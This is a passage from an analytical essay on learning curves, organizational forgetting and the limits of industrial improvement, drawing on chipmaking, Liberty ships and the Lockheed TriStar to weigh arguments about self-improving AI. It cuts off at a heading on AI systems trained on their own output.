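Their finding that experience carries over between products seems to conflict with Irwin and Klenow's, possibly because the two studies cover different chips and Irwin and Klenow counted experience only from the immediately preceding generation. Recent events at Intel are consistent with experience carrying over in part. Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that the yield of Intel's new 18A process had reached 70% by November 2026. In June, Intel's finance chief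 had admitted that 18A was too big a step, but said that the next process, 14A, was ahead of where 18A had been at the same stage (TechNews, *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利*, 2026). Engineers may well learn something from a difficult generation that helps with the next, though Intel also has every reason to speak well of its next process.

### How flattening curves add up to an exponential

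Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every three years, and each generation's cost per transistor is half the previous generation's at the same stage of production. Each generation follows its own 80% curve, and its output doubles five times before the next generation replaces it.

| Generation | Years | Starting cost per transistor | Final cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | 100 | 33 |
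| 2 | 3–6 | 50 | 16 |
| 3 | 6–9 | 25 | 8 |
| 4 | 9–12 | 12.5 | 4 |

Each generation starts out more expensive than the mature product it replaces, and its curve flattens. But the final cost falls by half every three years, or about 21% a year. If the factory had kept making the first generation at the same yearly rate, its cost after twelve years would have been 21 instead of 4.

In general, if each generation multiplies the starting cost by k and the factory makes m units of it, the final cost of the nth generation after the first is

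c = a·k^n·m^(−b)

With m constant, the long-run trend depends on k and the time between generations. The learning exponent b affects only the level of costs, so a steeper learning curve would lower every final cost in the table but leave the yearly percentage fall unchanged. If sales grow so that m doubles with each generation, costs fall by a further 20% per generation on an 80% curve.

For chips, k came mainly from making circuits smaller. Cutting line width by 30% roughly halves a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit on a wafer. Larger wafers also reduce the cost per chip by about 30%, according to Goldberg and colleagues. Both changes required new processes and equipment rather than repetition of an old process, and firms needed enough customers to pay for them. Goldberg and colleagues put the cost of a factory at about $2 billion, and the most advanced ones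 cost far more. In the early years, much of the money came from the American military, which bought 72% of all integrated circuits produced in 1965.

### The research behind Moore's law

Moore's law, a doubling of transistors per chip every two years, implies a continuous growth rate of 35% a year, or roughly a three-million-fold increase from 1971 to 2014. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that the research effort needed to sustain this growth had risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

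"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold while the growth rate of chip density stayed about the same, so research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. Other industry-wide measures of spending put the fall between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

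Bloom and colleagues summarize the relationship as

(dA/dt)/A = α·A^(−β)·S

where A is chip density, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Density can grow at a steady rate only if research effort grows at β times that rate. Effort grew by about 7% a year and density by 35%, so β is about 0.2. This was the mildest case of diminishing returns among those for which they could calculate β. For the American economy as a whole, β was 3.4.

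Even mild diminishing returns can greatly slow progress over decades. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the same equation implies that density would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold, and its growth rate would have fallen from 35% to about 9% a year.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth shouldn't be the default expectation, and that it is no surprise another doubling of chip density takes many more researchers when chips are already about 32 million times as dense as in 1970. This is a fair point about how to describe the record, because research has become vastly more productive when measured by transistors added to a chip per researcher. But the argument for an intelligence explosion is about proportional growth, and chip research has become less productive by that measure.

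### Why better chips did not set off an explosion

Chips are probably the strongest industrial example of improvements leading to further improvements. Engineers lay out and simulate new chips on computers, so each generation helps them design the next. People also found new uses for chips as they became cheaper and better, and the sales paid for more research.

In the equation, growth speeds up if research effort rises by more than about 14% with each doubling of density, and slows down if it rises by less. Effort in fact rose by about 14% per doubling, but this match follows from the method, because Bloom and colleagues calculated β on the assumption that growth was steady. Under this equation, an explosion would have required better chips to bring in research money faster than progress was getting harder. Industry plans may also have helped to keep the pace steady, since many research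 programmes treated the next doubling as a target.

Bloom and colleagues attribute the growth in research to fast-growing demand for better chips. That demand also had limits, and for most memory chips the feedback from lower costs to higher sales was too weak to accelerate by itself. Research effort also cannot keep growing by 7% a year indefinitely in an economy that grows more slowly, at least while research depends on hiring people.

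This record already includes the help that engineers got from better computers. Because the study measures effort by money spent, a faster computer at the same price counts as higher research productivity, not more effort. Research productivity still fell by 6.8% a year, so better design tools did not make up for the work getting harder.

One likely reason is that computers sped up only part of the work. If simulation and layout take half of the time to develop a new generation, making them instantaneous only doubles the pace. Engineers still have to install new equipment, run wafers through it and find out why the chips fail. Appleyard and colleagues note that the science of chipmaking is so incomplete that engineers must experiment a great deal. Memory chips had product cycles of three to five years, so a better chip could help engineers build its successor only after the slowest of these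 steps was finished.

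## How much organizations forget

Makers of memory chips usually gained little from their experience with the previous generation, because the product had changed. A firm can also lose know-how while making the same product, as people leave or get out of practice. Economists call this organizational forgetting. Wright's law does not account for it, because it gives the first unit a firm ever made the same weight as the latest one. Forgetting can put a limit on learning, even though the power law itself has none.

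### Why forgetting creates a ceiling

The usual model replaces cumulative output with effective experience, E, which loses a fixed share of its value each period:

E(t) = ρ·E(t−1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is output in period t, and ρ is the retention rate, the share of last period's experience that is still effective. Unit cost is a·E^(−b). If ρ is 1, E is cumulative output and the model reduces to Wright's law.

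Suppose output stays at q and ρ is below 1. Last period's output counts for ρq, the output before that for ρ²q, and so on, so after many periods

E = q + ρq + ρ²q + … = q/(1 − ρ)

At the ceiling, the firm loses as much experience each period as it gains. With an output of 100 units a month and a retention rate of 0.96, the ceiling is 100/0.04, or 2,500 units, since 4% of 2,500 is the 100 units added each month. The next table shows such a firm on an 80% curve, with its cost at the end of the first month set to 100.

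| Time | Cumulative output | Effective experience | Cost without forgetting | Cost with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 1,200 | 968 | 45 | 48 |
| 2 years | 2,400 | 1,561 | 36 | 41 |
| 5 years | 6,000 | 2,284 | 27 | 37 |
| 10 years | 12,000 | 2,481 | 21 | 36 |
| 20 years | 24,000 | 2,500 | 17 | 35 |

For the first year or two, the costs are so similar that the forgetting would be hard to detect from a short record. After five years, the firm that forgets has almost stopped improving, although it still has plenty to learn.

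The ceiling on experience depends on the rate of output. If the firm doubles its output to 200 units a month, the ceiling rises to 5,000 and the final cost falls by 20%, which an outsider could easily mistake for economies of scale. If it halves its output, its cost gradually rises by 25%. A firm at the ceiling that stops production for a year keeps 61% of its experience and restarts at a cost 17% higher.

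Steadily growing output removes the ceiling. If output grows by 25% a year, so does effective experience. With a retention rate of 0.96 a month, effective experience is about a third of cumulative output, which makes the firm's cost about 44% higher than it would be without forgetting. The cost still falls by 6.9% a year, the same rate as without forgetting.

Forgetting also changes the loop in which lower costs raise sales. If the firm loses experience at a rate δ, the loop equation becomes

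dE/dt = K·E^(εb) − δ·E

When the loop strength εb is below 1, forgetting makes experience level off at (K/δ)^(1/(1−εb)) instead of growing ever more slowly. When εb is above 1, the same formula gives the level of experience above which growth still runs away. Below that level, the firm forgets faster than it learns, so its experience shrinks.

Forgetting is therefore a possible reason to expect self-improving AI to hit a ceiling even if there is always more to learn. The argument applies to AI only if software can forget, and researchers disagree about how large ρ is even for firms.

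### The quarrel over the Liberty shipyards

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, introduced this model and fitted it to records from the wartime Liberty shipyards. They found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly, so cumulative output greatly overstated how much knowledge remained. Watkins (2001), in *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies*, reports their estimate as a loss of 25% a month. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, quotes a range of 15% to 25% from the complexity researcher César Hidalgo.

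Peter Thompson, whose archival work had already weakened the case for learning at these yards, then re-examined the case for forgetting in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007). Using data built from primary sources at the National Archives, he found rates of forgetting much lower than earlier estimates, and possibly zero. Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, but that range excludes zero.

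Small differences in the monthly rate matter a great deal:

| Monthly loss | Experience left after a year | Ceiling, in months of output |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | 4 |
| 15% | 14% | 7 |
| 6% | 48% | 17 |
| 4% | 61% | 25 |
| 3% | 69% | 33 |
| 0% | 100% | none |

If a yard lost 25% of its accumulated experience each month and its output held steady, that experience would get most of the way to its ceiling within half a year. Output per worker in the Liberty yards rose quickly for three years, so most of that gain would have had to come from faster production, new equipment or something other than accumulated experience.

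Thompson's richer data also let him control for changes in product mix. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship becomes less productive for a while, and an analyst who treats all ships alike may mistake this drop for forgetting. Thompson's lower estimates therefore seem more credible, and they cast considerable doubt on the most famous example of rapid forgetting.

### The Lockheed TriStar

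Benkard studied forgetting in the production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and annual output swung between 4 and 42 because the market was unstable. These swings make the TriStar a better test of forgetting than most military aircraft. Benkard points out that when production is smooth, the same data could fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with some.

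In Lockheed's records, direct labour hours per aircraft at first followed an ordinary learning curve, with a learning rate of 30%. The 112th aircraft, built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose, so a standard learning curve fits the whole series badly.

Adding a retention rate, ρ, to the model explained about four-fifths of the variation that the standard curve left unexplained. Benkard's main estimate of ρ is 0.96 a month, so Lockheed kept about 61% of its experience from one year to the next. The estimated learning rate rises to about 36%, because learning must be faster to offset the losses.

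This also explains how labour hours could keep rising after output had begun to recover. Lockheed had to add 4% to its effective experience every month to maintain it. As long as it built too few aircraft to do that, its effective experience kept falling, even if it was building more than the year before. At 42 aircraft a year, effective experience could eventually have reached 88 aircraft, but at four a year the limit was only about 8.

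Benkard tested several other explanations. Machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, more than two years before labour hours per aircraft reached a second peak with the 181st aircraft. That peak came when output reached its second high, whereas hours per aircraft should have been highest when output was lowest if Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll.

Part of the increase did come from a new product. In 1978 Lockheed began building the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage, alongside the older models. Benkard estimated that only about 70% of experience carried over between the two types. The first L-1011-500 therefore took about 25% more labour than an older model would have. When he assumed full transfer instead, the estimated retention rate fell from 0.960 to 0.952, because forgetting then had to account for some of the extra labour the new product required.

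Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski make the most direct challenge in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, where they argue that studies with too few variables can produce spuriously high rates of forgetting. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that Nickelsburg and Pilarski had studied the costs of another airliner, the MD-80, while working as economists for its maker, McDonnell Douglas. Their model included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance, which mattered because airlines sometimes demanded that a manufacturer take parts from unfinished airplanes. Without including organizational forgetting, the model closely tracked the MD-80's costs, even when they rose as output expanded.

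They also found that costs at both companies rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. The small rise is weak evidence against Benkard, because at his rate three months without any production would destroy about 12% of effective experience and raise labour hours by about 8%. The quick recovery fits his model less well, in which experience should take much longer to rebuild.

Kleiner and his co-authors had no data on parts shortages for the TriStar, so they used a proxy. When they included it, the estimated role of forgetting became much smaller. The MD-80 result is therefore firmer, but it concerns a different company. Lockheed probably did lose experience, given how long its labour hours stayed high. But the estimate of 4% a month may be too high if missing parts caused some of the increase in hours.

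Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) found forgetting in a group of 36 pizza stores. Benkard notes that the retention rate they found was much lower than his. Forgetting is hard to separate from scale in a pizza store, because the store needs a minimum staff even on a quiet night. Its cost per pizza therefore rises when orders fall, even if the staff have forgotten nothing.

### Factories that did not seem to forget

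Watkins tested the depreciation model on the prices the US Army paid for three armoured vehicles. For the M-113 personnel carrier, whose prices followed a 91% curve, the best fit had full retention, even though production fell after the Vietnam War. The M-1 Abrams tank gave almost the same result, with a 91.4% curve and full retention. For the M-60 tank, the best fit had no retention, but its 99.9% curve shows practically no learning to forget.

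These results are less decisive than they seem. Prices can change for reasons unrelated to the hours a vehicle takes to build, and Watkins found that new models accounted for most of the variation in price. For the M-113 and the M-60, the experience term in the depreciation model explained less than 5% of that variation. He also describes the theory of forgetting as one in which learning is essentially memoryless. That is close to the original Liberty ship estimates, but it doesn't describe a factory that retains 61% of its experience after a year.

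The strongest evidence against forgetting comes from a factory in a developing country that makes high-technology hardware components for an American company. *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) uses ten years of weekly data on the factory's shipments and workforce, and estimates a weekly retention rate of 1.001 (standard error 0.002). The 95% confidence interval rules out losses of more than about 14% a year, whereas Benkard's estimate for Lockheed implies 39%.

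Demand for this factory's products was growing, which generally makes forgetting harder to detect because effective and cumulative experience then grow at similar rates. But the estimate is precise enough that growth probably doesn't explain the result. Egelman and colleagues also accounted for product variety, which can look like forgetting when workers wrongly apply what they know about one product to another. Two of them, Argote and Epple, had found rapid forgetting in the Liberty yards, so they had no obvious reason to favour the opposite result.

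Egelman and colleagues list six earlier studies that found significant depreciation and two that found little or none. Organizations therefore seem unlikely to share a single retention rate. Some firms may never reach the forgetting ceiling because they lose too little knowledge or their output keeps growing.

### How organizations lose what they know

Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, lists several ways organizations can forget: individuals leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete, and the social networks through which people share knowledge decay. The retention rate combines all of these, so even a precise estimate doesn't identify which one caused the forgetting.

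Staff turnover is an obvious possible explanation for forgetting at Lockheed. It included moves within the company, so Lockheed could lose experience in a particular task without losing the person who had it. When the company cut jobs, its union contract let senior workers take the places of junior ones, who could in turn displace others. When a job opened up, Lockheed had to fill it from inside if possible, even if this meant retraining someone, and then fill the vacancy this created. A single opening could affect as many as ten positions. Lockheed's managers told Benkard that they had provoked the 1977 strike to get rid of this rule, but failed.

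Argote and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of hiring and firing on productivity in the Liberty yards. Turnover may matter less where a plant has built its knowledge into tools and procedures, as the car plant with the successful second shift apparently had.

People also forget when they stay in their jobs. The literature review in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a laboratory study, suggests that people forget little about tasks requiring continuous control, such as riding a bicycle, but a lot about procedures, such as operating a computer. Aircraft workers could spend up to four weeks on one assembly, so they might go a long time before repeating a step. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) used data on ambulance companies and their staff to separate the effects of turnover from those of fading individual skills. They found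 that organizational forgetting occurred and that fading skills contributed substantially to it.

There is much less evidence about lost records, because none of these estimates isolates their effect. The effect of a changed product is easier to detect, as with the L-1011-500, but it isn't quite forgetting. The workers still knew how to build the older airplane. Some of that knowledge no longer applied, but it would have applied again if Lockheed had dropped the new model.

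Routines can also break down when people stop using them or when managers rearrange the work. Lockheed moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice. The first move, midway through a production run, was disastrous for the programme, while the second, between two runs, had little effect. Small changes may do less harm, at least for experienced workers. Watkins observed in army plants that experienced machinists could cope with a hole in a new position without slowing down, but the same change disrupted beginners.

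Aircraft executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could reduce productivity by disrupting workers' routines, so companies kept their existing processes as long as they could. If they are right, the fear of losing experience can stop a firm from adopting better methods. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to redesign itself repeatedly without losing productivity in a similar way.

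### Forgetting and competition

Watkins concluded that if knowledge depreciates, experienced firms have no advantage and new competitors can enter at any time. This follows if firms forget almost everything. According to *Learning-By-Doing, Organizational Forgetting and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010), partial forgetting can have the opposite effect. In the paper's model of competition between firms, learning and forgetting together can lead to aggressive pricing and leave one firm dominant, which learning alone cannot do.

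The retention equation suggests why. Under Wright's law, a firm that takes all of its rival's customers for a year only stops the rival's costs from falling. If the rival retains 96% of its experience each month, the same year without sales raises its costs by 17% on an 80% curve. Forgetting makes each sale worth more to the leader, because the sale also denies the rival the production it needs to keep its skills. The leader must also keep selling to retain its own experience.

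Besanko and colleagues found outcomes ranging from moderate leadership to absolute dominance. They also found multiple equilibria, so the same costs and demand can support more than one stable pattern of prices and market shares, depending on how firms expect each other to behave. Even an economist who knew the exact learning exponent and retention rate might be unable to predict whether one firm would take over the market.

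The TriStar competed fiercely with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and Lockheed rarely sold it for more than the cost of building one more aircraft. These low prices did not make Lockheed dominant, and it ended production in the early 1980s with a total loss of several billion dollars.

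## Why learning slows and where it stops

Forgetting can stop a firm from improving while it still has plenty to learn. A firm that forgets nothing may also stop, either because no improvements are left or because finding the next one costs more than it would save. Models of learning are better at explaining why improvement slows than why it stops. The main evidence that it stops is a scattered set of factory records.

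### Improvement as a search

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that repeating essentially the same problem brings "sharply diminishing returns" (quoted in Clement), so steady progress needs a steady supply of new problems. In his model, new problems come from new machines, so he measured experience by how much equipment firms had bought over the years, not by how many units they had made. If firms stopped buying machines, they would stop learning, however much they produced.

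Arrow assumed diminishing returns, whereas Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, derived them from random search. Suppose a factory tries methods at random from a fixed set of possibilities and switches only when a new method is cheaper than the best so far. Suppose also that the cost of a random method is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n trials costs more than c only if all n of them do, which has probability (1 − c)^n. The expected cost of the best method is the area under that curve:

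E = ∫₀¹ (1 − c)^n dc = 1/(n + 1)

The expected cost is 1/10 after 9 trials and 1/100 after 99. After many trials, it approximately follows a power law with an exponent of 1, so each doubling of trials roughly halves the cost. The first doubling, from one trial to two, cuts it by only a third, from 1/2 to 1/3.

Two effects combine to produce the power law. A successful trial halves the cost on average, whatever the cost is at the time. But successes become rarer, because the nth trial has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. A factory can expect about three successes in its first 10 trials (counting the first trial as a success), then about 2.3 in the next 90 and another 2.3 in the next 900. Successes also come at irregular intervals, as improvements in real factories do.

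Most factories learn more slowly than this, as the model predicts if cheap methods are scarcer. If the chance that a random method costs less than a fraction c of the maximum is c^γ, then about one trial in n costs less than n^(−1/γ) of the maximum. The best of n trials therefore costs roughly that much, and the learning exponent b is 1/γ. If γ is 3, only one method in a thousand costs less than a tenth of the maximum, so a tenfold fall in cost takes about a thousand trials, roughly as on an 80% curve.

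The search can also end. If the best method in the set costs m and the others are spread evenly between m and 1, the expected cost is m + (1 − m)/(n + 1), which levels off at m.

Firms in this model don't get better at searching, and their thousandth trial is no better informed than their first. The model therefore shows how a firm can follow a learning curve for decades without the growing ability to improve that Good's argument requires. A firm that learned where to look could improve faster than the power law predicts, at least until it reached m. The model also measures experience in trials rather than units, so it yields Wright's law only if the number of trials per unit stays constant.

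### Parts that have to change together

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extended the search to products whose parts affect one another. In the model, an engineer picks a part at random. Changing it also changes the cost of other parts, d parts in all, and the engineer keeps the change only if their total cost falls. The learning exponent is then 1/(γd).

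The exponent falls as d rises because several new costs have to be low at once. If γ is 1, halving the cost of a part that stands alone makes the next success half as likely, while halving the cost of a group of three makes it one-eighth as likely.

| Parts that change together | Learning exponent | Curve | Increase in trials for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 times |
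| 2 | 0.50 | 71% | 100 times |
| 3 | 0.33 | 79% | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 0.25 | 84% | 10,000 times |
| 6 | 0.17 | 89% | 1 million times |

Having more parts prolongs the slow start but doesn't change the exponent. So a product with thousands of separate parts could improve faster in the long run than one with a few parts that all depend on each other.

In real products, some parts have more connections than others, which creates bottlenecks. In one of the simulated designs, the slowest part to improve needed changes to four parts at once, while the next slowest needed changes to two. The slowest part came to account for most of the cost. Total cost then plateaued for long stretches, although the search continued as before, until a rare success cut it sharply.

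McNerney and colleagues checked their formula against simulations, not factory records. The formula would be hard to apply to a factory because the value of d depends on whether one counts whole systems, such as a car's brakes, or every individual component.

### Limits on each product

In *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, the economist Alwyn Young (1993) argues that it is unrealistic to expect experience alone to raise productivity without limit. People have always produced goods, so unlimited learning would imply fairly steady progress throughout history. But Young points out that for millennia Europeans used a harness that choked their horses, until the Avars brought a better one in the sixth century. By his account, Chinese technology also hardly advanced for about 600 years after the Song dynasty.

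Shrinking gains can't explain this on their own. If productivity is proportional to experience raised to the power b, and the population grows at a steady rate w, productivity eventually grows at the rate bw/(1 − b). On an 80% curve, output per worker would nearly double as the population quadrupled. China's population rose enormously over those centuries, so Young concludes that learning must have a limit. But this argument assumes that people shared what they learned. If each village learned only from its own work, more villages would not have made any of them more experienced.

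In Young's model, every good has a minimum labour cost. A new good has a lower minimum than older ones but starts out inferior to them, and experience brings its cost down to that minimum. The steam engine, for example, was mainly a pump for mines when James Watt improved it in 1765, and waterwheels and turbines still supplied 48% of the power in American manufacturing in 1869. Once a good reaches its minimum cost, making more of it produces no further learning.

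Growth therefore depends on both research and production. If markets are small or invention is expensive, nobody invents anything and growth stops, however quickly workers learn. If markets are very large or invention is cheap, new goods appear faster than people can learn to make them well. The pace of learning then sets the pace of growth, and research subsidies don't raise long-run growth. Memory chip production is a good example of limited learning curves following one another, because learning restarted with each generation of chips.

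Young's limit applies only to what people learn incidentally while producing. He counted deliberate attempts to learn from production as research and accepted that they could sustain progress. His model is therefore a better argument against endless improvement through practice than against endless improvement by a machine whose task is to redesign itself.

### A floor under the curve

The simplest formula for limited learning adds a floor to Wright's law:

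c = m + a·x^(−b)

The floor, m, is the part of the cost that practice cannot remove, such as the price of materials or the minimum time a machine needs for each unit. Only the cost above the floor follows the power law.

A short production record can make a cost floor hard to see. Suppose the first unit costs 100, of which 10 is the floor and the other 90 follows an 80% curve. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first and hundredth units on a log-log plot will infer an 84% curve with no floor.

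| Unit | Actual cost | Forecaster's line | Actual saving from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 18% |
| 10 | 53 | 55 | 16% |
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 17 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 9 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 12 | 5 | 4% |

Over the first hundred units, the line is never off by more than about 4%, which is less than the ordinary scatter in factory data. It is about 15% too low at the thousandth unit, and by the ten-thousandth it is below the floor. Lockheed built only 250 TriStars, and Calship only 336 Liberty ships, so floors of this size would be hard to detect in such records.

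Averaging can hide limits too. In 2000 the psychologists Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that the power law found in experiments on practice was largely a result of averaging across people. Each person's record fitted an exponential better, meaning that each further trial removed the same share of what was left to gain. Suppose that after x trials a person still has a share e^(−kx) of the possible improvement left, and that the learning speed k varies between people according to an exponential distribution with mean κ. The average share left is then

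1/(1 + κx)

This has the same form as the expected cost in Muth's model. Fast learners finish early, leaving the slow ones, so the average improves more and more slowly even though each individual's percentage gain per trial stays the same.

A factory's labour hours are the sum of the hours spent on hundreds of tasks. The total could therefore follow a power law for years while each task approached its own limit, and it would level off only when the slowest-improving tasks had nearly reached their limits.

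### Records of curves that flattened

Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, examined whether the straight line on logarithmic paper described aircraft production accurately. His main argument, as Colasuonno summarizes it, is that an airplane's labour hours come from many departments, and a sum of power laws is itself a power law only if they all have the same exponent. The exponents differ between departments; another study from the 1950s found average curves of 75.4% for assembly and 87.1% for machining.

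Suppose the first unit of a product takes 75 hours of assembly and 25 of machining, and each follows the average curve for its kind of work. By the thousandth unit, assembly takes about 4.5 hours and machining 6.3. The learning rate for the whole product has fallen from 22% to 18%, although each department is still learning at its original rate. The overall rate will eventually approach machining's 13%. This slowdown is gradual and does not lead to a plateau.

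Asher found that the straight line worked for roughly the first 300 fighter aircraft. Extending it from the 100th aircraft to the 1,000th could give an error of more than 25%, while extending it from the 600th to the 1,000th made little difference. Many wartime curves had stayed straight for longer. He suggested this was because aircraft makers were switching from small batches to mass production during the war, and each new method lowered the floor before they got close to it.

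Other early studies differ on how common plateaus are. Conway and Schultz reported in 1959 that improvement in some factory operations suddenly slowed sharply while others kept improving at their old rate, and they never found out why. Alchian saw no sign in his aircraft data that costs had stopped falling, but he could not rule out that they would stop with longer production.

Nicholas Baloff's 1966 study of highly mechanized production found far more plateaus. In 20 of his 28 cases, productivity rose during a start-up phase and then fluctuated around a constant level. In the other eight, it was still rising when the data ended. Baloff thought the records for those eight were too short to show a plateau, but that is a guess. Some plateaus last for decades. Young cites a study of British steel rails in which experience had no detectable effect in the last 25 of the 50 years studied.

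Flattening curves are still a problem for military budgets, because estimators who assume constant learning will predict costs that are too low. Johnstone (2022), in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves*, describes an S-shaped pattern based on experience in the military aircraft industry. Labour hours fall slowly while engineers are still changing the design, then quickly in early production, and slowly again once the design and tools are mature. Johnstone attributes the last phase to managers solving the easy problems first and postponing the hard ones, sometimes indefinitely. He recommends fitting separate lines to different phases, but cites a study in which forecasts of later batches from earlier ones were off by about 25% under the best conditions.

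The largest recent test is Elshaw (2021), in *A New Learning Curve for Department of Defense Acquisition Programs*, which used production data for 169 American aircraft, missiles, munitions and their major components. It compared Wright's law with a formula by Boone in which the exponent shrinks as output grows:

c = a·x^(−b/(1 + x/s))

A smaller value of s makes the curve flatten sooner. Boone had already found that the formula fitted 46 weapon systems better than Wright's law did, and it also fitted the larger sample better. But Elshaw describes diminishing learning rates as "present but not pervasive" in the data, and few of the proposed causes helped predict where they occurred.

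The better fit is weak evidence of a floor. Boone's formula has an extra constant, s, and becomes Wright's law when s is very large, so it can nearly always fit at least as well as Wright's law. Boone did not test whether the formula predicts later costs from earlier ones. It would predict badly over long production runs, because its predicted costs eventually rise again. With s at 5,000, the highest value Boone allowed, the predicted cost starts to rise after about 870 units and drifts back towards the cost of the first unit.

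These studies suggest that plateaus are common in mechanized plants that run for a long time and less common in aircraft production. The samples differ too much to give a general rate. Published curves probably also understate how often learning fails. A participant at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Uses and Abuses of Learning, Experience, and Knowledge Curves* pointed out that technologies that never reach production leave no curve to study.

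### Costs that rose with experience

Some costs have risen with experience. At the same workshop, the energy researcher Nebojsa Nakicenovic gave American and French nuclear reactors and the TriStar as examples. The engineer Edward Rubin had studied the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from the exhaust of coal power stations. Its cost often rose considerably over the first few installations before falling along an ordinary learning curve.

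In *Inside the Learning Curve*, Lapré (2011) cites a review of more than 100 studies that found learning curves ranging from 55% to 108%. On a 108% curve, cost rises by 8% with each doubling of experience.

Reactor costs could rise even as builders learned, because later reactors often had to meet stricter safety rules, and many were larger and more complicated. The product was changing, as it was with the B-17, whose later versions carried more equipment. Nuclear power is therefore a poor example of a firm reaching the limit of what it can learn, but it shows that new requirements can add more to costs than learning saves.

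### What causes a plateau

Researchers have not agreed on what causes plateaus. According to Elshaw, a 1998 study by Li and Rajagopalan found no evidence for or against the usual explanations and attributed plateaus to forgetting. But each explanation can be tested against at least some of the records.

Extra effort can sometimes break a plateau, which suggests that the plateau was not a physical limit. Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* gives two cases. In the first, a subcontractor's costs had levelled off, as the subcontractor had expected. Its customer, an aircraft manufacturer, then sent a team to show the staff how to keep improving, and costs began to fall again along the curve the customer had predicted. In the second, a new machine took about four weeks to reach its rated capacity. The company was about to move its engineers elsewhere, but a consultant noticed that output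 was still following a learning curve and persuaded the company to keep them on the job. Within four months the machine was producing three times its rated output.

*Profit from the Learning Curve* also mentions a Cornell University study of two products that seemed to have reached a plateau but showed further learning when another firm took them over. This evidence is less convincing because the new firm may only have been catching up with the old one. Hirschmann was also trying to persuade managers that improvement can always continue, so he had little reason to look for plateaus that lasted. His cases show that some apparent limits are not physical, but they don't show how many.

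They fit better with the idea that plateaus begin when managers stop trying. Hirschmann mentions several studies in which progress stopped once workers met the planners' original time estimate for the job. Colasuonno gives an economic reason for stopping. A team of engineers costs about the same every month, but when output is steady, the monthly savings it produces shrink. Eventually the company gains more by moving the engineers to a newer product.

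Colasuonno thought military contractors might keep trying to improve for longer because a good record could help them win the next contract. This would explain why Baloff found so many plateaus and Alchian found none. But the difference could also arise because Baloff's plants were more mechanized, or because many wartime aircraft went out of production after only a few years. Colasuonno suggested a much better test, which is to check whether plateaus begin when key staff leave for other work.

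More effort does not always help. At one aircraft company, costs were not falling as planned because engineers added changes of their own whenever the government requested one. The general manager moved 15% of the engineers to another contract, then did so twice more, and costs began to fall as expected. Lapré describes a factory making steel cord for tyres where some quality projects sped up the reduction of waste and others slowed it. The successful projects established both why a solution worked and how to apply it, while the harmful ones produced a theory that nobody had made to work on the factory floor.

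Some plateaus are only gaps between improvements. Hirschmann's figures for maintenance work at an oil refinery seemed to level off by 1956, but by 1958 they were back on the earlier trend. In Muth's model, a factory that has made n trials has an even chance of finding nothing better in the next n, so a plateau as long as its whole previous history would not be surprising. Unless one bottleneck accounts for most of its cost, a large factory should improve more smoothly, because it searches for improvements to many parts at once.

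A curve can also flatten or turn upward because production is about to end. Near the end of a contract, the company moves workers to other production lines, and the remaining work becomes inefficient. This probably explains part of the increase in labour hours on Boeing's last B-17s. The end of production cannot explain Baloff's plateaus, which came after the start-up phase and could last a long time.

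In mechanized plants, limited equipment and declining effort probably combine to slow learning. Engineers at oil refineries got more out of cracking units, which turn heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol, by removing one bottleneck after another. In Hirschmann's data, one unit had reached about 116% of its design capacity after a year and a half, and another about 125% after four years. Each further bottleneck took more money and ingenuity to remove. The industry made larger gains by designing new units. By 1955, a new unit needed a third as much steel as the original 1942 design for the same capacity.

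## Experiments on AI systems trained on their own output

To find out why an AI system's progress slows, researchers can train the same model twice, change one part of the process and compare the two curves, which nobody can do with a wartime bomber plant. In the experiments below, systems learn from self-generated data, meaning games, solutions or text they produced. Most of the experiments repeat four steps: the system generates attempts, something judges them, a filter selects some, and further training makes similar outputs more likely. The experiments differ most in how outputs are judged. Some use a verifier, an external check on whether an output is right, such as the rules of a game, a program that tests code, or a proof checker. In others, the model judges the outputs itself.

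### A model that marks its own answers

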